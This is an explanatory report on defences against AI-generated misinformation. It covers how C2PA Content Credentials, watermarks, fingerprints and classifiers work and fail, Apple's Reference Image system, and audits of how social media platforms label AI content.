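# Provenance Metadata and Combined Classifiers as Defences Against AI-Generated Misinformation

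## What can show where an image, video or recording came from

Provenance is a file's origin and editing history, including which camera, program or person produced it. It has become harder to establish because generated material now easily passes for recorded material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. Companies, standards bodies and legislators have responded with technical tools for establishing provenance. The best known are provenance metadata, a record of origin and edits stored with the file, and watermarks, signals hidden in the picture or sound. Registries of fingerprints find copies of known items, and classifiers estimate from the content alone whether AI made it. Many current proposals combine several of these tools so that one can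 catch what another misses.

A newsroom might receive a realistic picture of smoke pouring from a city hall during a protest, forwarded by a reader from a group chat. There was no fire, and somebody made the picture with an image generator. The picture editor can call the fire brigade and look for other photographs from the same street, which may be enough to establish that the picture is fake. The file itself may also hold evidence, and the editor has four places to look for it.

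### Four kinds of signal

Cameras and editing programs have long stored metadata in files, such as the time, the place and the camera settings. Anyone can alter this metadata with ordinary software, so it is weak evidence when someone has a reason to lie. Signed metadata is much harder to alter unnoticed. The main standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft helped to found. The public knows this signed metadata as Content Credentials. The standard uses three cryptographic techniques.

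A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's bytes. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing a single byte gives a very different one, and no one has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A record that contains a picture's hash therefore matches only that exact file.

A digital signature protects the record. The signer has two linked keys, which are long numbers, and publishes one while keeping the other private. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the record. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the record, and only the holder of the private key could have produced that signature.

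A certificate is still needed to show whose key it is. It is a signed statement from an issuer that a particular public key belongs to a particular company, device or program. A checking tool has a trust list of the issuers whose certificates it accepts.

If the hash, signature and certificate all check out, the editor knows that the file has not changed since signing and that the named signer's key was used to sign the description attached to it. This only works if the company behind the camera or generator signs the file and everyone who handles it afterwards leaves the record in place. The record is often lost, because screenshots do not include it and some social media sites remove it on upload. The picture from the group chat would probably arrive without a record, and the editor could conclude almost nothing from that, since most files in circulation never had one.

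A watermark is more likely than metadata to stay with a picture, because it is part of the image and can survive a screenshot or a change of file format. An encoder adds it during or just after generation by changing the pixels slightly, in a way that viewers do not notice but a matching detector can find. The mark holds little data, often just an identifying number, though that number can point to a fuller record kept elsewhere. An editor can check for a watermark only if the generator's developer embedded one and whoever controls the detector lets the editor use it. Some developers keep detectors in-house, others share them with selected journalists and platforms, and a few publish them. Open access lets more people check pictures, but an attacker who can query a detector freely may learn from its results how the mark works.

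Watermark detection is statistical, so finding a company's watermark makes it likely, but not certain, that a picture came from that company's system. If the detector doesn't find the watermark, the picture could still be AI-generated. It may have come from a different generator or from one that adds no watermark, or the watermark may have degraded.

A fingerprint, like a hash, is a short code computed from the content, but it is designed to stay the same, or nearly so, when someone resizes or compresses the picture (hence its other name, "soft hash"). Online services already use fingerprints to spot known images of child abuse and copies of copyrighted video. Fingerprinting doesn't require adding anything to the file, but someone must have already entered the original in a registry, and the registry's keeper must answer the editor's query. For instance, an image company could store a fingerprint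 of everything its generator produces.

A fingerprint match indicates that a picture closely resembles a registered one, but it does not show that the two are identical. A small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint, and two unrelated pictures can have the same fingerprint. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends that a person compare the candidates by eye. If the search finds no match, the item may simply be missing from that registry.

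Classifiers need no cooperation from anyone. Developers train them on large numbers of real and AI-made examples, and the trained classifier gives each new item a score. A false positive is a genuine photograph that the classifier flags as AI-made, and a missed detection is an AI-made picture that it doesn't flag. Whoever runs the classifier chooses the score at which it flags an item. Lowering that threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs.

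Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, treats detecting AI-generated content as a statistical test. The tester assumes that an item is natural, caps the false positive rate at, say, 1 per cent, and then tries to miss as few fakes as possible. But developers can make AI-generated content more and more like natural content, and the more the two overlap, the less any such test can separate them. Watermarks avoid this problem because the developer deliberately shifts the generator's output using a secret key, and the shift remains however lifelike the output becomes.

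The performance of current classifiers depends heavily on the conditions. Young and colleagues guess that good proprietary ones reach about 95 per cent accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research on off-the-shelf image detectors, which found that precision, the share of flagged items that really are AI-made, was below 70 per cent for leading generators on hard test sets. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, how far the editor should believe a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of AI-made items among everything the newsroom checks. A picture that raises no flag may still be fake, because a good fake would also resemble the real photographs in the classifier's training data.

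### Made by AI, made by whom, and true

Whether AI made an item, who made it, and whether what it shows is true are separate questions, though discussions of these tools often confuse them. Suppose the reader had sent a genuine photograph of a fire at the same city hall ten years ago and said it was taken today. A valid signature might even confirm that a camera took it, but the reader's claim would still be false. A newspaper could also publish an AI-made illustration of how a real fire spread that is correct in every detail.

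Each signal answers only some of these questions. A classifier addresses only whether AI was used. A watermark can identify the company whose generator produced the picture, but not the person who typed the request. Signed metadata can name a signer and list the edits, but its value depends on how trustworthy the signer is. Young and colleagues stress that a valid record does not prove the content true, and that its statements may be wrong even when every cryptographic check succeeds, particularly if the signing happened on a computer whose owner controls the software. None of the four signals tests whether there was a fire, though a reliable record of the date or place of capture can help the editor find out.

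Whether an image, video or recording is AI-generated doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. Phones apply AI touch-ups without the photographer noticing, and an editing tool may have removed a lamp post or a person. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of captured and generated material. The editor then needs to know what changed and where, which an "AI" label alone doesn't show.

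### What combining the signals promises, and what an opponent can try

Signals are worth combining because they fail in different circumstances. In the newsroom example, the group chat has stripped the signed record. If the generator also added a watermark, the number in it can lead the editor to a stored copy of that record. If the watermark is gone too, a fingerprint search may still find the original. If the company kept nothing, a classifier can give an estimate.

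Combining these tools works best when the maker of the generator takes part. Signed metadata, watermarks and, in most cases, fingerprint registries all depend on that maker, so their gaps are less independent than they look. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer can produce a picture that none of the three can identify. That leaves only the classifier, the least dependable tool. Combining the tools is therefore likely to help most when ordinary users of mainstream services make pictures that lose their records by accident.

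An opponent can try to defeat the system by removal, forgery or reversal. Removal leaves an AI-made picture with no signal of where it came from, so it looks like the many other files of unknown origin, which may be all the opponent wants. Anyone who has the file can remove its metadata, but removing a robust watermark usually takes technical skill.

Forgery attaches a provenance signal to a file it does not belong to. To forge signed metadata, the opponent needs to use a signing key that checking tools accept, for example through a stolen certificate, and can then make a fake look like a camera photograph. To forge a watermark, the opponent needs to know the scheme or have a way to copy a mark from one picture to another. The detector then reports a valid number that belongs to something else. Successful forgery does more damage than removal because it gives the editor a positive reason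 to believe something false.

Reversal makes authentic material look synthetic. If the fire was real, someone who wants the public to doubt it could pass the genuine photograph through an AI editing tool that changes a trivial detail. The tool correctly records that AI altered the picture, and a website that shows only a short "AI" label then discredits a true photograph without any technical failure. Young and colleagues use "reversal" more broadly, to include making synthetic material look authentic. They also list a cruder attack, overloading a checking service so that it cannot answer while a false story spreads. They expect the most capable adversaries, such as states, to be able to undermine metadata, watermarks and fingerprints alike.

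Experts in the field generally rate these methods favourably, but with heavy reservations. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, judge that watermarks and metadata make it easier to identify AI-made content and the system behind it, but that some modifications can remove or forge both. They call classifiers useful but potentially unreliable, with results that vary between kinds of media. They are more hopeful about combining the methods, which they say can make up for one another's limits within a wider set of standards and policies. They cite only one study for this, so it is better treated as a reasonable expectation than a settled result. Three months earlier, in an update to the previous edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025, *International AI Safety Report*) noted that developers were still applying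 the tools inconsistently.

### Why text is harder

These methods help least with written text. Signed metadata needs a file format that can hold it, and Young and colleagues find that, for text, the C2PA standard supports this only in formats such as PDF and Office documents. A paragraph copied out of such a document loses its metadata.

Text can be watermarked, but only through the choice of words. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary at each step into favoured and disfavoured words, and the language model chooses favoured words more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key counts the favoured words. A short text has too few words for a reliable count. Paraphrasing changes the words, and therefore the divisions that the detector has to reconstruct.

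Tests support this, though the size of the loss varies. *VOW* (2026) proposes a new text watermark and compares it with several older ones. Swapping 30 per cent of the eligible words for synonyms left most schemes detectable in longer passages. After a language model paraphrased the text, VOW's detection rate fell below 10 per cent, and none of the schemes remained reliable. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a smaller decline for a different design. Its detector still recognised 34.9 per cent of paraphrased texts from one model and 57.0 per cent from another, while flagging at most 1.1 per cent of paraphrased texts that had never carried the watermark.

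In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) paraphrased texts carrying one of three watermarks. Of 200 paraphrases whose originals the detectors had recognised, 199 lost the watermark. The experiment was small, with 30 original texts per method, and the detectors missed between 70 and 83 per cent of those originals before any paraphrasing. It also used an open-source version of Google's SynthID watermark, which may differ from the system Google runs. The result therefore reflects the weak set-up as much as the effect of paraphrasing.

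Better designs may narrow the gap. *PASA* (2026) ties the watermark to a passage's meaning instead of its exact words. In its developers' tests, it held up best under paraphrase, even with heavy reordering, while word-level schemes degraded sharply. For now, a missing watermark in a text that someone may have rewritten is almost no evidence of where the text came from. Young and colleagues limited their analysis to images, audio and video, where the methods are more reliable and companies already use them at scale. California's provenance law covers the same three media.

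## Content Credentials: how a signed record of origin is made and checked

Of the four signals, only signed metadata can show an editor in any detail which device or program made a file, what happened to it afterwards and whose key signed each step. The C2PA standard for signed metadata grew out of two projects that began separately in 2019.

In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a photo-verification company, formed C2PA, a coalition that joined two earlier efforts. Adobe had started the first, the Content Authenticity Initiative, with the New York Times and Twitter. C2PA describes that initiative's aim as letting creators claim authorship while helping audiences decide what to trust. The BBC, CBC Radio Canada, Microsoft and the New York Times had started the second, Project Origin, to fight disinformation in digital news by having publishers attach a signal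 to what they release. C2PA (2021) promised technical standards for certifying the source and history of media, as a response to disinformation, misinformation and online fraud.

The specification has a narrower aim than the announcement. According to the C2PA guiding principles quoted in it, the standard should only check whether a record belongs to its file, is correctly formed and has not been tampered with, without judging whether the record is "good" or "bad".

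Version 1.0 of the C2PA standard came out in December 2021. Version 2.0, in January 2024, brought the largest change of direction. Until then, a record could name people and organisations as actors in a file's history. C2PA took identified humans out of the core standard and introduced a default trust list meant for hardware and software, so the claims in a record now come mainly from a camera or a program. Version 2.1, in September 2024, addressed all the security vulnerabilities publicly known by then. Version 2.3, in December 2025, added live video and plain text, extending the standard beyond the PDF and Office documents that Young and colleagues described. Version 2.4 followed in April 2026.

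### One photograph, from the shutter to the check

Suppose a newspaper's photographer covers a real fire at the city hall with a camera that supports Content Credentials. When she presses the shutter, the camera's software writes a set of assertions about the picture. In the specification's example of a photograph, these assertions include details of the camera, its GPS location, a thumbnail and the hashes that tie the record to the image. Another assertion lists actions. Every standard manifest must contain either an "opened" action, for something that already existed, or a "created" action, for something new, which is the one the camera uses.

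The hash of the picture is the hard binding. It cannot cover the whole file, because the file also contains the record in which the hash is written. The software therefore leaves out the record's bytes and notes which ones it left out. Since version 2.2, the signer may also exclude the sections that hold ordinary, unsigned metadata. A picture agency can then add captions later, but somebody else could also rewrite captions in those sections without any check failing.

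Next the software writes a claim, which lists every assertion together with its hash, and signs the claim with the camera's private key. If H is the hash function, the links look like this:

- the hard-binding assertion, A₁, contains H(picture);
- the claim, C, contains H(A₁), H(A₂) and so on for the other assertions;
- the signature covers C.

If a forger changes one pixel, H(picture) no longer matches the value in A₁. Correcting A₁ changes H(A₁), which then no longer matches the value in C. Correcting C invalidates the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make a new one that matches the camera's certificate. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest, which the camera embeds in the JPEG file. The manifest usually adds only some kilobytes. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the camera can create the manifest without an internet connection because it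 can store its key and certificate in advance.

The certificate will eventually expire, and its issuer may revoke it earlier if somebody steals the key. A validator that opens the file in ten years must therefore determine whether the camera signed it before the certificate expired or was revoked. To make this possible, an outside service called a time-stamping authority takes a hash and returns it with the current time under its own signature. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these services. With a trusted timestamp, validators can go on checking the record indefinitely. If the camera was offline, software can add the timestamp later in a further manifest, an option introduced in version 2.1. The timestamp shows only that the signature existed by a certain moment. If a photographer uploads her pictures the next morning, the editor must rely on the camera's own clock to tell whether she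 took them at noon or at midnight.

The newspaper's picture desk crops and brightens the photograph in an editing program that also supports the standard. The program opens the file, validates the camera's manifest and then writes a second manifest for the new version. This manifest lists an "opened" action, the crop and the change of brightness, and it contains a new hash because the pixels have changed. It also includes an ingredient assertion, which points back to the camera's manifest. The editing program signs the new manifest with its own key. The file now carries both manifests. The latest is called the active manifest, and its hash should match the file.

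The camera's hash refers to an original that the newspaper's readers do not have. Their software can still check the camera's signature, but it cannot check that the published picture started out as the one the camera signed. For that, it has to rely on the editing program's record that the original passed its checks at the time. C2PA acknowledges in its FAQs that without the ingredient's data, a validator can confirm only that an earlier validation took place. Each edit therefore adds a program that the reader has to trust. If the desk had used a program that does not support the standard, the saved file would have had either no manifest or one whose hash no longer matched.

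A reader now puts the published picture into a validator, which works through these checks:

1. It finds the active manifest and checks that its structure follows the specification.
2. It uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the claim.
3. It follows the certificate to its issuer, looks for that issuer on the trust list, and uses the timestamp to establish that the certificate was valid and unrevoked at the time of signing.
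4. It recomputes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
5. It recomputes the hash of the covered part of the file and compares it with the hard binding.
6. It checks as much as it can of the ingredients, here the camera's manifest.

Since version 2.1, the specification has distinguished between well-formed, valid and trusted manifests. A well-formed manifest has the right structure. A valid one also passes the cryptographic checks, and a trusted one also has a signer whose certificate traces back to the trust list. A manifest can be valid without being trusted, because anyone can create a key pair and certificate and sign a manifest with them. In a sample result from OpenAI's developer documentation, the program receives the state "trusted", the issuer's name, the model and the time of generation.

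### How a record declares that AI made something

If an image generator had made the picture, the steps would be the same, but one assertion would differ. The "created" action has a field called digitalSourceType, and C2PA's implementation guidance gives the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia for content that a trained model produced. A website can look for this value to label AI pictures automatically. The signature covers the value, so a check would reveal if someone had changed it to the one for a camera.

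The value is still only the signer's statement, and a valid signature does not make it true. Every check would pass even if a generator's developer left the field out, or a faulty camera signed a picture it had never taken.

C2PA's public explanations sometimes blur the difference between altering a signed record and creating a false one. The FAQs tell consumers that they can trust the data to be correct because a trusted implementation signed it, and that faking Content Credentials would require breaking current cryptographic standards. Altering an existing record would require that, but someone could create a false one by obtaining a trusted key or inducing a trusted product to sign something untrue. A record's reliability therefore depends on who may sign and how well they protect their keys. Researchers have also found weaknesses in the specification itself.

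### Trust lists and the conformance programme

The certificates are X.509 certificates, the same general type that web browsers use to recognise websites. C2PA (2025) explains that it preferred established technologies so that existing systems could adopt the standard easily. The issuers on C2PA's trust list are called certification authorities. An authority must meet C2PA's certificate policy to get on the list, and may then issue signing certificates to products that C2PA has approved.

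This arrangement is recent. In its early years, C2PA used an Interim Trust List to determine which signers its public checking site, Verify, showed as known. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026. Certificates issued under it work until they expire, and anything signed with them before then remains valid under the older rules, but other tools need not accept the old list. A news photograph from early 2025 can therefore appear as trusted in one tool and as the work of an unknown signer in another, although nothing is wrong with the file.

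Approval comes through the conformance programme, which C2PA soft-launched in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, and which took full effect later that year. It covers "generator products", which write and sign records, "validator products", which read them, and the certification authorities. According to the Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant signs a legal agreement and submits diagrams and documents showing how the product works, including how it creates and stores its keys and what protects it from misuse. C2PA's staff review these with the applicant, and successful products appear on a public list.

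The programme has two assurance levels for products that sign, and the higher one requires stronger security. The issuer writes the level into the signing certificate, where a validator can read it. The levels come from the programme's certificate policy and security requirements, not from version 2.3 of the specification. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, though an individual phone may hold a certificate with a lower level than its model's maximum. Slides published in November by LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation project, list four levels, so C2PA seems to plan to add more.

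A listed product's level expresses confidence that its signed claims reflect how the product is meant to behave, not that the claims are true. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk Scott Perry gave shortly before the launch, explains that applicants in the first phase would declare their own compliance, because auditing was complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Conformance in that phase is therefore closer to a reviewed declaration than to an audit. Still, the programme gives C2PA a contract with each company and a list from which it can remove a product that turns out to be insecure, and the interim arrangement offered much less of that.

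### Who signs, and who shows the result

C2PA (2026) reported on its fifth anniversary that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* gives the same number, but as the size of the initiative's membership. A company can join without ever signing a file, so the number probably reflects interest more than use, and individual products are better evidence of adoption.

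OpenAI has documented its practices more fully than most AI companies. It began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, and later to output from ImageGen and its video generator, Sora. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company was a conforming generator under the programme by May 2026. With the same announcement, OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to images as a backup for lost metadata. It extended the watermark to audio in July.

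Signing has also reached cameras and phones. Sony's PXW-Z300, released in July 2025, is the first camcorder to support the standard for video, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*. Engadget's *Google Pixel 10 phones will narc on AI-edited images* describes the Pixel 10 range as the first with Content Credentials built into the phone's own camera app. The phones matter more for provenance because they have far more users, and most pictures of unexpected events come from bystanders with phones.

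Newsrooms were among the founders of Content Credentials, but many are still deciding whether to use them. In July, IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, published a guide for broadcasters, publishers and agencies considering the credentials that answers questions about cost, security and privacy. Newsrooms' reasons for wanting them may also be changing. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), reports from a summit in Tokyo that people first hoped the standard would expose fakes, but that its role is now increasingly to prove that genuine footage is genuine. His main case is Ukraine's public broadcaster in wartime. He also notes that broadcasters in Japan cannot send the credentials over the air with the programme.

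The British government announced in October 2026 that it would try the same thing for a few weeks on some of its digital content. According to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, readers will be able to see who created an item, whether somebody edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official government channel. That last promise goes beyond the core standard, which since version 2.0 has not attributed content to people or organisations. The government presumably relies on an extension. The Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate body, maintains one that lets a named person or organisation claim a file.

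All of these products sign files, but whether anyone sees the result depends on other products, and the conformance programme rightly treats the two separately. Sony's camcorder can sign every second of footage, but viewers see that record only if the website or app that plays the video reads the manifest and displays it. For now, much of the display takes place on special checking pages, such as C2PA's Verify site and Adobe's Inspect tool, to which the UK government sends the public. OpenAI's page accepts images, audio and PDFs, but it checks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools, and when it finds none it gives no verdict on where the file came from. People have to be suspicious before they visit such a page. Displaying the record on social media, where people first see most pictures, would reach far more of them. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, as C2PA (2026) announced,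 but many platforms lose the record on upload.

### Apple's separate system

Apple, which calls the iPhone the world's most popular camera, has not adopted C2PA for its photographs. In June 2026, TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026) reported that Apple would mark AI-generated photos with Google's watermark. In September, Apple introduced Reference Image, its own signed record for real photos, on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

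The photographer must first choose the new mode. The main camera's sensor then restarts in a strict state and signs the raw pixel data as it captures them, before the phone's operating system can access them. A separate security chip signs values from elsewhere in the phone, such as the zoom. To establish the time of capture, the phone fetches signed time tokens from Apple every 15 minutes on average, keeps the latest, and fetches another after the shot. The photograph must have been taken between the two, which is more reliable evidence than a camera's clock. If the photographer wants a viewable picture, the phone sends the signed data, called a "digital negative", to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which check the signatures, process the image minimally and sign the result. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot tell whether two of them came from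 the same phone.

Apple (2026) justifies its separate design with two main objections to C2PA. The first is that C2PA attaches its record after capture and then certifies a chain of edits, so a compromise at any point undermines everything after it, and a viewer cannot notice. The city hall photograph shows that this is largely correct, since the newspaper's readers had to trust the editing program. Apple avoids the problem by not recording edits. The photographer can alter the ordinary photo freely while the reference image stays unchanged, and anyone with both can compare them by eye. But a newspaper that publishes a cropped and brightened version then lacks the signed account of its picture desk's edits that C2PA offers.

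The other objection is that a C2PA record may compromise privacy by tying a picture to a particular device or person. This depends on the implementation. A camera that signs everything with one certificate links all its pictures to each other, but the maker can avoid this by issuing each device many certificates.

Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS helped to develop C2PA's analysis of possible harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), he considers Apple's method of capture the most reliable so far for showing that a photograph depicts reality, and praises its separation of trust from identity and its ability to revoke fraudulent images. He also points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks detect a photograph of a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference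 Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same problem and noted that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The screen problem is serious, because a person could photograph a generated fire on a good monitor and the sensor would correctly sign the light that reached it. C2PA cameras have the same weakness, since a signature on sensor data cannot distinguish a scene from a picture of one.

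### What a record can reveal about its maker

A detailed record of a file's history can also reveal a lot about the person who made it. The sample photograph in C2PA's specification, for example, includes its GPS position. This is useful evidence when a press photographer covers a public fire, but it reveals the home address of someone who films police violence from her own window.

WITNESS has described a less obvious case, which Masnick (2026) retells. A documentary film-maker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to investigative journalists anonymously. Her production software supports C2PA because her international distributors demand it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country, as people usually do. Although she has used no AI, a system that many people support as a way of labelling AI could identify her as the source.

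As the World Privacy Forum notes, C2PA's own harms document accepts that people could lose control over their personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech. To address these risks, C2PA makes adoption opt-in and strongly encourages companies to let creators control which data goes into a record. Since version 2.0, the core standard no longer names people. It also permits redaction, meaning that a later manifest can remove certain assertions, such as a location, from an earlier one. The later manifest must declare the removal, and nobody can alter an assertion.

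Each of these helps, but each depends on somebody other than the person at risk. The film-maker did not really opt in, since her distributors required the software. Companies are "strongly encouraged" but not obliged to offer controls, so a company may give her few or hide them in a menu. Names are no longer part of the core standard, but whether they are recorded now depends on extensions and the software's own account settings. Redaction works only if she knows what the file contains and has a tool that can remove it, and it does not affect copies she has already sent.

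She could also strip out the whole record before sending the footage. The World Privacy Forum is concerned that people may come to distrust content that lacks metadata. If journalists did so, they would be most suspicious of the sources who had the most to lose by keeping their metadata.

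## Posting tests: what happens to the record on social media

A file can also lose its record without anybody deciding to remove it, often just by being posted on social media. Journalists have tested this by uploading AI-made pictures and videos that carried a record, then checking whether the posts other users saw still had the record and whether they had a label saying that AI made them. A platform can show the label and still lose the record if it reads the metadata on upload and then deletes it.

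The simplest test is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025). Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's generator, and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming Sora and OpenAI. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight deleted the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers must click to see, and its wording, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI.

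A test of one video cannot give a rate, but all eight platforms deleted the record, which suggests that deletion was normal for video. The missing labels are harder to judge, because the companies had promised different things. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, so they plainly failed to do what they had promised. Meta and Pinterest had announced labels for images only. Snapchat appeared to have no ties to the standard, and X had belonged to the coalition only as Twitter, before Elon Musk bought it. Google, which owns YouTube, replied that adoption would take time.

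The reporters also found that OpenAI's version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor Content Credentials to its videos, so even a platform that checked every upload perfectly would have found no record in them.

### Two audits by Indicator

In the same month Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta published a much larger audit for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Over three weeks they put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best on AI images, labelling 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, which they could have done without another company's cooperation. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok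 did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time.

Mantzarlis repeated the test in March 2026, posting more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent, and was the only platform that had not improved since October. Some of the improvement probably came from the generators, since Indicator also found that Google had begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently.

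By late November 2026 Indicator had published no third round. In August it tested the AI companies' own detectors. It found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors. AI Identifiers tested nine major platforms in June, and Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's overview, reports that only three took in signed files automatically. Obstacles on the others included file-transfer limits and older publishing systems that strip metadata. That test seems to have covered more than social media, so its result does not update Indicator's.

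The Post's test and Indicator's two audits checked whether social media platforms would identify AI-generated content that nobody had tried to disguise. The testers used well-known tools from companies that had committed to marking their output. The results therefore don't show how well platforms would catch someone evading a label. The audits also included no genuine photographs, so they can't show how often platforms wrongly label real pictures as AI-made.

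### Why items went unlabelled

The March results show a pattern only when sorted by the tool that made each item. IPTC, whose vocabulary includes the value that marks an item as AI-made, worked out much of that pattern.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from OpenAI and Google, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Items from OpenAI and Meta, but not from Google |
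| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% of images | Some of Meta's images |

OpenAI and Google write the value that marks an item as AI-generated into a signed C2PA manifest. Meta AI writes the same value into Digital Source Type, an unsigned metadata field maintained by IPTC. LinkedIn read manifests but not the field, so it missed everything from Meta. Instagram seemed to do the reverse, which would explain why it recognised only images from Meta, its parent company, though it missed some of those too. If the three generators supplied roughly equal numbers of items, LinkedIn's 67 per cent corresponds to the items from OpenAI and Google.

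Pinterest reached the same figure for a different reason. It was apparently the only platform that looked in both places, but Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler records. The common standard therefore did not guarantee that one member's software could read another's files. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that it did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos made on its meta.ai site. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* describes Meta as using C2PA signals to label content on Instagram, Facebook and Threads, which does not fit what Instagram did in the March audit.

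IPTC recommends that every generator write both the field and the manifest. This would take little work and, judging by the March evidence, would have raised almost every platform's score. But the field is unsigned metadata, so anyone can change it. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) shows that it can also be lost by accident. Image files have two containers for IPTC data, and the AI field exists only in the newer one, so a program that keeps only the older container preserves the photographer's name and deletes the AI label. A platform that trusts the field can label the pictures of people who leave it alone, but has no protection against someone who adds it to a genuine photograph.

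Some items had probably lost their metadata before the platform checked for it. Indicator found that the result depended partly on the device used to upload the file, as well as on the generator and the platform. A phone or app may convert a picture before sending it, which could explain why the device mattered.

In other cases the platform had the information and did not show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read the data but sometimes used it only internally. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, covers more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags from TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Most of the YouTube labels were in the expanded description, where few people would see them, though a few videos on sensitive subjects carried a more prominent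 one. Kuipers also found an error that the audits could not measure, as YouTube often labelled videos that did not meet its own criteria. TikTok left many videos unlabelled that did meet its criteria.

A platform may also label one copy of an item and not the next. In June 2025 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled on an audio clip that appeared weeks before a parliamentary election, in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians apparently discussed how to rig the vote. Meta had decided not to label the clip, although it was probably manipulated. Euronews (2025) reports that the board called Meta's failure to label every instance of the same manipulated media "incoherent and unjustifiable". Metadata would not have settled this case, since whoever makes such a clip has no reason to attach a record to it. Once a person has judged a clip, though, platforms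 can find its copies using fingerprints, which they already use for other purposes.

### Why platforms remove the record

When somebody uploads a picture or video, a platform usually makes copies in several sizes and qualities, so that a phone on a slow connection gets a small file and a large screen gets a sharper one. The old manifest's hard binding would not match these copies. To keep a working record, the platform would have to write and sign a new manifest for each copy, as the newspaper's editing program did.

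Preserving provenance metadata takes extra work on every upload and adds some kilobytes to every copy. The added size matters little in a video but much more in a thumbnail that the platform sends out millions of times. *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, a guide for scientists from the US government's Office of Research Integrity, lists bandwidth as one reason platforms strip metadata and advises researchers to send original files directly to journals or repositories.

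The guide's other reason for deleting metadata is privacy. Deleting all of it removes the place of capture without the platform having to decide which fields are dangerous. This would have helped the documentary film-maker in WITNESS's example. A platform that began to preserve Content Credentials without letting users see and edit them first would expose people who are now protected by default.

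A platform can still read the manifest when a file arrives, show a label and serve stripped copies. LinkedIn's results with OpenAI and Google show that this works. But the label stays on that platform. If a viewer downloads the video and sends it to a group chat, the file has no record for the next platform to read. TikTok (2025) acknowledges that labels may disappear when people re-upload or edit content elsewhere. It addresses this with an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read, which lets it recognise its own material when it comes back but does not help other platforms or newsrooms.

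### Three billion labels

TikTok appears much more successful in its own figures than in the audits. In November 2025 the company said it had helped label over 1.3 billion videos, and in July 2026 C2PA announced that the total had passed 3 billion pieces of content. C2PA's chair, Clement Wolf, cited TikTok's early, large-scale use as proof that provenance is valuable in practice.

A count of labels doesn't show what share of AI content a platform labelled, because it leaves out how much people posted. Three billion labels would mean that TikTok had caught about 90 per cent of AI items if users had posted 3.3 billion, but 30 per cent if they had posted 10 billion. The count can also rise while the share falls, if AI content grows faster than the labelling. In Indicator's March audit, which fell between TikTok's two announcements, the platform labelled about one item in three.

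The total of 3 billion also combines labels from Content Credentials, from invisible watermarks and from creators who declare their own use of AI, so it does not show how many labels exist because a platform read a signed record. Kuipers found that creators had applied most of the TikTok labels in her sample and the platform very few. However, she sampled videos whose makers used AI-related hashtags, and such people may be more willing than others to declare AI.

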